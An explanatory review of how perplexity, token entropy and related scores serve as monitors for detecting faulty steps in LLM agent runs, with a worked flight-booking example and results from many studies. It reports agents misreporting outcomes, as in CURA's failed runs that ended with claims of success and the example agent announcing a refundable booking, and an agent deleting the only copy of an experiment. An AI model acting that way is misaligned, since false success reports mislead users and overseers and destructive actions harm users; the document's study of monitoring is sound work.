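# Perplexity, tree search and self-critique as ways to detect errors in LLM agents

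## Agent runs, faulty steps and how a detector is scored

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment form. One wrong step can ruin the rest of the run, and the agent's final message doesn't reliably show whether this has happened. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with the agent claiming success, and none ended with it reporting failure.

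Researchers who build automatic detectors for such errors often compare them with three older methods. Perplexity measures how improbable an agent's words were under its own model. In Tree of Thoughts, a model proposes several possible next steps and scores them. In Reflexion, an agent writes a critique of a failed attempt and uses it when trying again. Only perplexity can be used as a detector unchanged. Tree of Thoughts and Reflexion were designed to help agents succeed more often, so their output has to be converted into an error signal first.

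### The agent loop

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually at random with likelier tokens favored, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A developer with access to the model can record the probability it gave each token in the output with almost no extra computation.

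*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model writes a thought in plain language, then an action that a program can execute, such as a search. The program executes the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes more. One round of thought, action and observation is a step, and all the steps in one attempt make up a run, or trajectory. The context at step t is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the agent draws its next action from a distribution π(aₜ | cₜ). Thoughts also count as actions, but they change nothing outside the context.

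Because the context keeps everything, a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to every later step. Observations come from outside the agent, from a website or a user, so the agent's probabilities for its own thoughts and actions do not cover them. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) expresses the total uncertainty of a run as a sum with separate terms for actions and observations, and points out that nobody has an easy way to compute the observation terms.

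### A booking that goes wrong

Take an invented example. A user tells an agent to book a refundable flight, and the run goes like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for flights on the right date | A list of flights |
| 2 | Opens the fares for one of them | Basic, non-refundable, €140; Flex, refundable, €195 |
| 3 | Writes, fluently, that Basic suits the traveller best, and selects it | Basic is in the basket |
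| 4 | Enters the passenger's details | The form goes through |
| 5 | Pays | A confirmation; the airline gives no refunds |
| 6 | Tells the user that the refundable flight is booked | The run ends |

People use the word "error" for four different things here.

One is a locally wrong step, meaning a step that is wrong given the information the agent had at that point. Step 3 qualifies because the fare rules were already in the context. If the airline's page had wrongly listed Basic as refundable, the same click would have been a sound step with a bad result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and explicitly rules out hindsight. Steps 5 and 6 are also locally wrong. Step 4 is harder to classify, because typing the passenger's name correctly is harmless in itself but is also part of buying the wrong ticket.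 *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) settles such cases with a propagation rule, under which annotators mark every later step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask. A monitor that doesn't flag step 4 has missed an error under this rule, but is correct under a rule that judges each step separately.

The first wrong step is step 3 on either rule.

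The decisive step is the one after which the task can no longer succeed. Here it is step 5, because the agent could still go back and choose Flex until the payment went through. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compute this point by finding the agent's earliest change to the database after which the correct actions no longer lead to the goal. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, instead call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and take the earliest such error, which here is step 3. A detector that names step 3 would get full credit under their definition and none under Naagarajan and Streif's. From here on, "decisive step" means the point of no return, which is more useful for a monitor because it sets the deadline for a warning.

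The last of these is the failed run, in which the user ends up with the wrong ticket. Small changes to the example show how it differs from the others. If the agent rereads the fare page at step 4 and switches to Flex, the run contains a wrong step but succeeds. If the agent gives up after step 4 and hands the task to a human, the run fails although it could still have reached the goal, so it has no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures they replayed.

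Both variants are common. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. In Fan and colleagues' data, 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the benchmark. An agent can also do damage in a run that passes. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

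### Where the labels come from

Scoring a detector requires knowing which steps were wrong, and the obvious way to find out is to have people label them. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failure logs, which took each expert between 23 and 31 hours. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and debated those until they agreed.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) doubts that there is always one correct answer about which step caused a failure. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, only 16.2% were flagged by all three, and 56.1% were flagged by just one. The experts disagreed about what a correct run would have looked like. For example, one might expect a web search first, while another would accept starting with code.

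Other teams report much higher agreement. Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on the location of the first mistake (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), and Fan and colleagues' agreed on 89.1% of steps. The difference is partly due to counting, since the 89.1% includes the easy steps that both annotators judged correct, while In and colleagues' percentages leave those out. The instructions probably matter too. Rahman's and Fan's annotators had a rule for what counts as wrong, whereas In and colleagues deliberately didn't tell theirs how a run should go. Higher agreement under a rule doesn't prove that the rule picks out the step that matters.

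A model can label the runs instead at a fraction of the cost, but less accurately. Rahman and colleagues tried six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best result was finding the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Newer models may do better. Unclear questions also cause some of the errors in such tests. One model judge that Naagarajan and Streif tested matched the label in 41% of one set of airline runs, and in 85% once they explained that when an agent simply gave up, the label marks the point where it did so.

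A score can also be circular if the detector being tested helped create the labels. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used agreement between models to label excessive permissions in an agent's configuration. Any model that voted on those labels would catch every case by construction, so they had to use a different model for the test.

The third source is replay. A researcher restores the environment to its state just before a step, substitutes another action and lets the same agent continue. If the run now succeeds, the failure could still be averted at that step. Replay needs an environment that can be rewound, which rules out a real airline, for example. It also needs a control, because agents sample their words at random and a second try may succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replays the agent's original action at the same step as a placebo, and subtracts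 its success rate from that of the substituted action. The runs came from tasks that the agents had failed repeatedly, yet restarting at a random step with the original action still led to success 27.7% of the time, so without the placebo many steps would have been wrongly labelled as faulty.

Rewinding a run can fail to reproduce it exactly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the original, and resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the gap came from superficial differences in the printed text, such as the expiry times in login tokens. When only the databases and final verdicts were compared, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets. But a live agent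 reads the printed text, so even superficial differences could change its behavior.

Some researchers plant a fault in a successful run so they don't have to search for one, as *AgenTracer* (2025) did for part of its data. Planting a fault can leave clues to its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a collection of runs in which the agents' reasoning stops after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

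### Three jobs for a monitor

A monitor is any procedure that reads a run and raises an alarm about a step or about the whole run. The alarm can warn somebody before an action takes effect, locate the fault afterwards, or trigger a correction such as a retry or a handover to a stronger model. *PrefixGuard* (2026) compares the first two jobs to a cockpit alarm and an aircraft's black box. In the booking example, a warning has to come before the payment at step 5, when the monitor has only the first four steps and the pending action to work from and the outcome is still unknown. A monitor that looks for the fault afterwards has all six steps and, usually, the information that the run failed.

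A model that is good at correcting finished runs may be worse at supervising live ones. Canale and Soulis tested models in both roles on the same 62 failing runs. Given the finished run, GPT-6.1 Sol proposed corrections that raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points over the placebo. As a live supervisor, shown each irreversible action before it executed, it raised the rate by 30.6 points, the smallest gain of the five supervisors tested. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear gap, so the difference may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

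Correction needs to be tested separately from detection, by measuring whether it improves results. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, found that intervening in response to alarms that did well on detection never produced better results than leaving the robot alone.

### Scores, and why most alarms can be false

Most detectors give each step or run a score, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so it doesn't measure how many alarms a user would see.

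With a threshold in place, three further measures apply. Recall is the share of faulty cases that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and it depends heavily on how common faults are. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 steps are faulty, and that a monitor has 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
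|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Sound steps | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 alarms are correct, so precision is 27%. The same arithmetic applies to whole runs. At a 10% false-alarm rate, Naagarajan and Streif's detector has a precision of 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% fail. They recommend using it to rank runs for human review.

Where failures are common, precision can make a monitor look better than it is. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) evaluates a monitor with a precision of 0.54 on an agent that got 70% of tasks wrong. Of the 186 tasks the monitor stopped, 100 would have gone wrong, but stopping 186 at random would have caught about 130 failures.

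The longer a run, the more likely it is to trigger a false alarm. If a monitor flags each sound step with a probability of 10%, and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a flawless 50-step run is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Reducing that chance to 10% would require a per-step rate of about 0.2%. False alarms may not be independent, though, because a monitor that misreads something early in a run may keep misreading it, which would concentrate them in fewer runs. Real errors do cluster in Rahman and colleagues' data, where 3% to 5% of steps were wrong after a sound step, compared with 40% to 58% after a wrong one.

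Some recent monitors control false alarms over the whole run instead. The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (2026) learns from complete runs but, in use, has only the steps so far to work from. Its error budget trades false interventions against missed failures. The monitor in *CURA* had a false-alarm limit of 10% and an actual rate of 6.6%. It caught 42.3% of failures, at a median of 31 steps before the end of the run.

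### What each method looks at

Perplexity, Tree of Thoughts and Reflexion would each judge step 3 of the booking on different evidence. Perplexity uses the model's probabilities for the tokens in which the agent praised and selected the Basic fare. Tree of Thoughts compares the step with alternatives, such as selecting Flex or going back to the list of flights. Reflexion uses the agent's written review of its own attempt. In the original design, the agent writes this review after the attempt has failed, when the ticket is already paid for.

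## Perplexity as a measure of an agent's uncertainty about a step

Researchers often compute perplexity on human-written text to test how well a model predicts it. A monitor computes perplexity on the agent's own output and treats a high value as a sign that the step may be wrong.

### The formula

Let x be the context and y₁, …, y_L the tokens of an action. The probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given x and the tokens before it:

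p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁…y_{L−1})

Every extra token makes this product smaller, so a long action looks improbable just because it is long. Taking the L-th root of the product corrects for this and gives an average probability per token (the geometric mean). Perplexity is 1 divided by that average. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying many small numbers, which leads to the standard form:

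PPL = exp(−(1/L) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁))

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. If the model picks each token from k equally likely options, the perplexity is k.

### A worked example

In step 3 of the booking example, the agent selects the Basic fare. Suppose that the command has five tokens:

| Token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
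| select | 0.98 | 0.0202 |
| _fare | 0.97 | 0.0305 |
| ( | 0.99 | 0.0101 |
| Basic | 0.55 | 0.5978 |
| ) | 0.98 | 0.0202 |

The last column adds up to 0.6788. Dividing by 5 gives 0.1358, so the perplexity is exp(0.1358), or about 1.15. Nearly all of the sum comes from the word "Basic", the only token that involved a real choice.

Suppose the website needs a longer command that also includes the flight number, the date and the number of passengers. This command has 20 tokens, with "Basic" still at 0.55 and the other nineteen at 0.98. The sum is 0.9817, the average is 0.0491, and the perplexity is about 1.05. The agent is just as unsure about the fare, but a monitor with a threshold of 1.10 would flag the short command and miss the long one.

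One way to avoid this problem is to score only the part of the command that matters, here the name of the fare. Another is to use the lowest token probability in the action, which is 0.55 in both cases. Other methods give more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) groups these methods with perplexity because they use the same token probabilities.

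### Other measures of uncertainty

Sequence probability is the product from above without the correction for length. Researchers normally take its negative logarithm, so a higher score means more uncertainty. The five-token command then scores 0.68 and the long one 0.98, the opposite order from perplexity. But length can also distort this score. A command of 34 tokens at 0.98 each scores 0.69, slightly more than the five-token command, even though it contains no doubtful choice.

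Mean token entropy computes −Σ p log p over the whole vocabulary at each position, then averages over positions. If "Basic" had 55% and "Flex" had the other 45%, the entropy at that position would be 0.69. If the other 45% were instead split evenly among 45 words, it would be 2.40. Perplexity is the same in both cases because it only uses the 55%.

Semantic entropy accounts for the different ways a model can express the same decision. The model writes several complete answers, a program groups those with the same meaning, and the score is the entropy over the groups. "Take the Basic fare" and "choose Basic" would go in the same group.

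The last two measures rely on the model's assessment of its own work. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when prompted to judge whether its proposed action is correct. Verbalized confidence is a number the model writes down. In one setup that Matsnev tests, the agent gives a confidence between 0 and 1 and an explanation in the same response as its action.

| Measure | Extra model calls per step | Needs token probabilities? |
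|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | Yes, for the tokens written |
| Sequence probability | None | Yes, for the tokens written |
| Mean token entropy | None | Yes, for the whole vocabulary |
| Semantic entropy | Several full answers, plus the grouping | Not if the program just counts answers |
| P(True) | One short call | Yes, for one token |
| Verbalized confidence | None, if the agent adds it to its response | No |

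Verbalized confidence is the easiest measure of uncertainty to get from a commercial model. Matsnev considers this kind of prompting the only practical option for agents built on closed models, but names overconfidence as a main weakness. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

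### Scoring the action or the reasoning

A monitor can compute perplexity on the agent's thought or on its action. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) compared the two in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and heating it. The agent wrote its thought in one call to the model, then chose its action in a second call by copying one line from a list of available commands.

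They recorded 100 runs by the open model Qwen3-80B, with 2,411 steps in total. GPT-5.2 acted as the judge and labelled 1,555 steps correct and 856 incorrect. The AUROC of each score was as follows:

| Score | On the action | On the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |

Perplexity on the action scores 0.684, which is better than guessing, but it still wrongly orders nearly a third of the pairs made up of one incorrect and one correct step.

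All three scores worked better on the action than on the reasoning, although the difference was small for sequence probability. The same thought can be worded in different ways, so many of its improbable tokens probably have nothing to do with the decision. The sequence probability score also grows with the length of the text, and it may have done better than the other two on the reasoning because the agent wrote more when it had difficulty. Piatrashyn and colleagues did not test this.

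They also tried a dozen measures that require several samples of the action, including semantic entropy, which scored 0.665. None beat perplexity, even though they use several times as much compute. This may be specific to the setup, because when the agent has to copy a command word for word, there are few different wordings for semantic entropy to group together.

The labels limit how far these results apply to other agents. The judge's instructions defined a bad step as one that repeats an action without benefit, returns to a place the agent has already searched, handles an irrelevant object or wanders around. These are mostly wasted steps, which differ from mistakes such as confidently buying the wrong ticket. Piatrashyn and colleagues do not report having humans check the labels.

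### From a score to an alarm

A threshold on the uncertainty score determines which steps to flag. In ReDAct, when a step's score crosses the threshold, a larger and more expensive model reasons from scratch and picks the action itself. Piatrashyn and colleagues call this deferral.

They set the threshold so that the large model would step in five times per run on average. To find it, they treated every score in the 100 recorded runs as a possible threshold and picked the one that would have produced closest to five alarms per run. This method needs no labels, but it doesn't show how many of the alarms are right.

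The comparison that matters is with deferral at random, because a stronger model will help somewhat wherever it steps in. For this baseline, each step had the same chance of going to the large model, again with a target of five calls per run. These are the results on 400 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one:

| Setup | Tasks solved | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Total cost |
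|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Deferral at random | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Deferral by perplexity | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 |

Deferral by perplexity did as well as GPT-5.2 alone with about 15% of the calls. But random deferral provided 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement over the small model. Perplexity added the other 3.8, and the standard deviations of the two results are 1.1 and 2.6 points, so this difference alone could be luck.

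Other results make luck a less likely explanation. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that deferral guided by uncertainty beat random deferral for every combination of models and environments they tested. In MiniGrid, where the agent must find a key and open a door, deferral based on perplexity solved 95.0% of tasks with 697 calls to GPT-5.2, while random deferral solved 93.0% with 892 calls. GPT-5.2 alone solved 99.0%. The comparison was less fair in ALFWorld with Llama3.3-70B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, because perplexity triggered 1,426 calls and random deferral only 1,099.

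Deferring on perplexity cost more than deferring at random in the table because the alarms came late. When a run went badly, the small model became increasingly uncertain, so most of the calls fell in the later steps, when the context is longer and each call costs more. Late alarms are also less useful to anyone who wants a warning before the decisive step.

Acting on alarms also changes the scores that follow. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose the threshold on runs in which the small model acted alone. Once the large model takes over a step, the run continues from a different situation, and later scores no longer follow the distribution used to set the threshold. With GPT-5.2, the monitor made about 3.6 calls per run instead of the planned five. Random deferral, which doesn't use scores, made 3.7, so much of the shortfall is probably due to shorter runs. Failed runs continue to the limit of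 50 steps, so rescuing one leaves fewer steps to defer. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest setting the threshold during a warm-up period with deferral already switched on.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, calibrate with deferral switched on. Their agent runs a small model on a local device and can defer to a larger model in the cloud. It has two thresholds. One determines when the small model has thought long enough, based on a probe that reads its internal activity. The other is a limit on the action's perplexity, above which the cloud model takes over.

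They choose both thresholds with a statistical procedure called Learn-Then-Test. The developer first sets a minimum success rate and a maximum share of steps that may go to the cloud. The procedure then tests each pair of thresholds in a grid on calibration tasks. A pair passes only if its results would be very unlikely from a system that broke either limit. Testing more pairs makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the test for each pair is stricter when the grid is larger. Among the pairs that pass, the procedure selects the one with the least thinking.

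On MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, the minimum success rate was 69% and the grid had 45 pairs. Farzaneh and Simeone accepted a 10% risk of choosing a bad pair, so each pair needed a p-value below 0.10/45, or 0.0022. In one of their data splits, the winning pair solved 123 of 154 calibration problems, which gives a p-value of 0.0018. The small model without deferral solved 119, or 77%, but failed the test because its p-value was 0.013.

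The chosen thresholds are guaranteed, with at least 90% probability, to meet the limits on success rate and cloud calls on average. This guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, and it doesn't limit how many faulty steps the monitor misses. ReDAct's budget rule has no comparable guarantee.

A guaranteed minimum also does not imply an improvement. On MBPP, the calibrated system solved 71.4% of the test problems, compared with 71.9% for the small model with full-length thinking and no deferral. The calibrated system did save computation, using 64% fewer thinking tokens.

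Farzaneh and Simeone's thresholds also show that a perplexity limit doesn't transfer between tasks. Like Piatrashyn and colleagues, they use the logarithm of perplexity, which ranks steps in the same order. Converted to ordinary perplexity, their limit was 1.09 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 1.37 on HotpotQA, where the agent searches several documents for facts. The five-token booking command, with a perplexity of 1.15, would trigger an alarm under the first limit but not the second.

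The timing of the measurement matters as well. On GSM8K problems that the small model got wrong, the perplexity of its answer fell as the model kept thinking, and by the end it was too low to trigger deferral. Stopping the thinking early kept it high enough. Early stopping raised the share of problems deferred from 8% to 26% and the share solved from 86.4% to 89.0%. Some of that gain must come from using the better model more often, and Farzaneh and Simeone did not compare the result with random deferral at the same rate.

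Even perfect error detection would have left 54 of the 1,300 GSM8K problems unsolved, because neither model could solve them. Only the large model solved another 147, and only the small model solved another 73. Deferring exactly those 147 to the large model would have raised accuracy from the small model's 84.5% to 95.8%, while deferring any of the 73 would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

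### Scoring each step or the whole run

A monitor can score each step separately or give the whole run one score. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) tested both approaches on CoQA, a collection of conversations that average 13.5 questions each, in which later questions often depend on earlier answers. A fine-tuned Llama model answered 81.2% of the questions correctly, but it answered every question correctly in only 16.1% of the conversations.

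The study reported a score related to perplexity, called self-certainty, but not perplexity itself. Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from giving every token an equal chance, and it was chosen because it consistently did better than other scores based on token probabilities. One score for the whole conversation had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing. Scoring each answer separately raised the AUROC to 0.849 and, at a threshold that caught 90% of the errors, cut the false-alarm rate from 95% to 37%.

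The likely reason is dilution, as in the booking example. One wrong answer among thirteen hardly changes an average over the whole conversation. With a separate score for each answer, the monitor can flag the conversation as soon as one answer looks doubtful.

On GSM8K, however, scoring each step lowered self-certainty's AUROC from 0.649 to 0.395. A value below 0.5 means that the model tended to be more certain when it was wrong. In this test the model wrote a formula at each step, sent it to a calculator and continued with the result. Mavi and colleagues think that the calculator's output distorted the probabilities. This is discouraging for monitoring agents, because agents routinely use tools, and the GSM8K setup resembles an agent's run more closely than a conversation does.

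A model that Mavi and colleagues trained to predict errors did much better in both tests, with an AUROC of 0.952 on CoQA and 0.907 on GSM8K when it scored each step. Unlike perplexity, it needs labelled examples of right and wrong steps.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that steps with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues show that calibrated scores for single steps do not imply a calibrated score for the whole run. In a run of ten steps, each with a calibrated confidence of 90%, the chance that all ten are correct depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. It is 35% if the errors are independent, 90% if they all fall in the same 10% of runs, and zero if every run contains exactly one error.

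### Which providers reveal token probabilities

None of this works without the probabilities, and the leading providers restrict access to them. Developers know them as "logprobs", short for log probabilities.

Google introduced log probabilities for its Gemini models on its cloud platform in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) recommended them for building more reliable applications. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence from newer models was a bug. The reply was that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. It didn't mention Gemini 4. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests that had worked until that day now produced an error.

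At OpenAI, access to token probabilities depends on the model and its settings. In March 2026, developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* received them from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The requests they posted had reasoning switched off, and one developer quoted an error message saying that reasoning models do not support the feature. If that rule still applies, GPT-6.1 Sol cannot return token probabilities, because OpenAI's guide lists no setting that turns its reasoning off. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra has such a setting.

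Switching off reasoning may not be enough to get token probabilities for an agent's actions, because these are usually tool calls in a fixed format. A user in the thread *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* wrote that the probabilities are missing when the model calls a function. In January 2026, a developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that they also came back empty when the output had to follow a set structure. These reports are about particular models, and OpenAI may have changed the behavior since.

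Anthropic lets developers send requests to Claude in OpenAI's format. An older version of its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, lists the log probability setting as "Ignored". The current version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, says that the service silently ignores most unsupported settings. A developer who requests log probabilities may therefore get a normal answer with neither the probabilities nor an error message.

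Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record its probabilities, and Piatrashyn and colleagues note that most companies hosting such models provide them too. ReDAct needs probabilities only from its small model, so GPT-5.2 could serve as the large one. If an agent runs entirely on a closed model, a developer can use an open model to compute the perplexity of the agent's output, but this measures the open model's uncertainty rather than the agent's.

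## Why a confident step can be wrong and an uncertain one right

Perplexity works as an alarm only if several things are true:

1. Improbable wording means that the model is in doubt about the action.
2. The model is wrong more often when its probabilities are low.
3. Whatever makes a step wrong is visible to the model.
4. A program can combine the scores of single steps into a judgement on the whole run.

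A monitor that only flags single steps can do without the last premise. It needs the other three.

### Doubt about words and doubt about actions

Perplexity can rise even when a model is certain what to do, because there may be many ways to say it. Suppose the agent in the booking example has settled on Flex and could begin its thought with any of four equally likely words. Each has a probability of 0.25, so whichever it picks adds 1.39 to the sum that perplexity averages. The word "Basic" in the earlier example had a probability of 0.55 and added only 0.60, although it reflected real doubt about the fare. A monitor that scores the thought by perplexity would therefore give the choice of opening word more than twice the weight of that doubt.

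Rigid formats have the opposite effect and dilute real doubt, as in the 20-token booking command.

Copying can also hide doubt. Once the agent has written "I'll take Basic" in its thought, the model will give "Basic" in the command a probability close to 1, because it is repeating a recent word. Any doubt was in the probabilities of the thought, mixed with noise from the choice of wording. Copying doesn't remove the whole signal, though, since perplexity in ReDAct still worked better on the action than on the reasoning.

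*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) computes entropy over the agent's legal actions instead of over words. The agent handles customer requests for a simulated online shop. At each point it can call one of 16 tools or reply to the user, which gives it 17 options. The method divides the probability that the model starts a tool call among the tools, according to the probabilities of their names, and assigns the remaining probability to the reply. The entropy of these 17 numbers is 0 if the model is certain and 2.83 if all options are equally likely.

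This measure is unaffected by wording, but it also leaves out the tool's arguments. The agent uses the same tool to select Basic or Flex, so the entropy would be close to 0 even if the agent had no idea which fare to take. Listing all the complete commands, as in ALFWorld, would solve this, but a real booking site allows far too many to list.

Real doubt about the action can be harmless too. If two airlines offer the same refundable fare at the same price, an agent that picks each with 50% probability has an entropy of 0.69, but either choice is correct. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a high uncertainty score doesn't show whether the agent lacks knowledge or has several good options.

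### Whether low probabilities go with errors

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, tested the link between uncertainty and errors on SLATE, a set of simulated e-commerce tasks. The agent follows a written plan and chooses a tool for each step from a library of 1,000. They computed the entropy of each tool choice by the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and counted a choice as an error if it differed from the tool in the reference plan. Of the 582 steps they analyzed, 349 were errors. The error rate rose with entropy:

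| Entropy of the tool choice | Steps | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.64 | 365 | 184 | 50.7% |
| 0.64 to 1.28 | 116 | 79 | 68.1% |
| 1.28 to 1.92 | 67 | 52 | 77.6% |
| 1.92 to 2.56 | 21 | 20 | 95.2% |
| 2.56 to 3.20 | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

Nearly all of the most uncertain choices were wrong, but so were half of the most confident ones. A monitor that flagged every choice above 0.64 would miss 184 of the 349 errors. If steps in the same row count as ties, the table implies an AUROC of about 0.64. Wei and colleagues conclude that entropy is useful for deciding which steps to revisit first, but not for separating right steps from wrong ones. They attribute the confident errors to the size of the library, which contains many similar tools.

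They also report a mean entropy of 0.052 for correct steps and 0.119 for errors. These means must be on a different scale from the table, because the errors in its upper four rows alone would put the mean for errors above 0.5. The table's rows add up to 584 steps, not 582. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of the result.

The labels are a bigger problem, because some of the 349 "errors" were probably sound choices. When Wei and colleagues later repaired 68 failed runs by trying other tools at uncertain steps, about half of the repairs used a tool that had a different name from the reference tool but gave an equivalent result. Such mislabelling could affect the uncertain steps most, since a model that knows several suitable tools will divide its probability among them.

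A model's uncertainty can also stay low throughout a long, wrong solution. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, recorded token entropy while two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, worked on difficult math and science questions. Some long runs with wrong answers had low average entropy, both when the model answered directly and when it used tools through OpenCode, a program that runs the agent loop. Entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether or not the final answer was right. This is probably because the result narrows down what the model will write next, even if the model is using it in a mistaken solution.

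These findings show that low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but not how often low-entropy answers are wrong, because Zhou and colleagues give no AUROC. A low average over a long run can also hide a few very uncertain tokens. However, Xu and colleagues describe earlier work in which entropy fell in clean runs and rose from the middle onward in runs where tools returned faulty results.

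Later training can weaken the link between a language model's probabilities and the correctness of its answers. A model first learns to predict text, and it scores best at this stage when its probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text. Developers then tune it on human preferences, which rewards answers people like but does not directly reward accurate probabilities. Lin and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found it mixed. Large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompts, but preference tuning can reduce calibration and make stated confidence too high.

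A monitor can still work when the model is overconfident. If tuning raised all the probabilities but still ranked the steps in the same order, AUROC would stay the same and the developer would only have to move the threshold. But if the developer kept the old threshold after a model update, the monitor could stop raising most of its alarms without the developer noticing.

### Errors that hardly affect the probabilities

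*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studies agents that make up values for required fields when the user hasn't given them. In one example, the user says only that they want to fly to Sydney, but the booking tool also needs a departure city and a date. An agent that enters a date without asking has made an error under the paper's definition, even if it guesses correctly, because nothing in the conversation supports the date.

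They tested several detectors on tool calls by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One set of tasks resembled the training data but used new tools, and the other came from an unfamiliar collection. These were the AUROCs:

| Detector | Similar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 |
| Token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| Simple probe of the agent's internal activity | 0.782 | 0.616 |
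| Separate model that reads the conversation and the call | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Trained add-on to the agent's own model | 0.966 | 0.925 |

Token entropy was somewhat useful on the similar tasks and no better than guessing on the unfamiliar ones. The agent often gave invented values a probability above 80% and gave low probabilities to some values the user had provided. Semantic entropy failed because the sampled calls mostly had the same meaning, so there was little disagreement to measure.

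The separate model was about the same size as the agent, yet it found evidence of the error by reading the conversation. Both it and the add-on had the advantage of training on labelled examples, but their test was slightly harder than the other detectors' because their data included calls to the wrong tool. So an error can be visible in the context, and even leave traces in the model's internal activity, without lowering the probabilities of the words the model writes. With an agent based on Llama, though, the add-on's AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was only 0.649.

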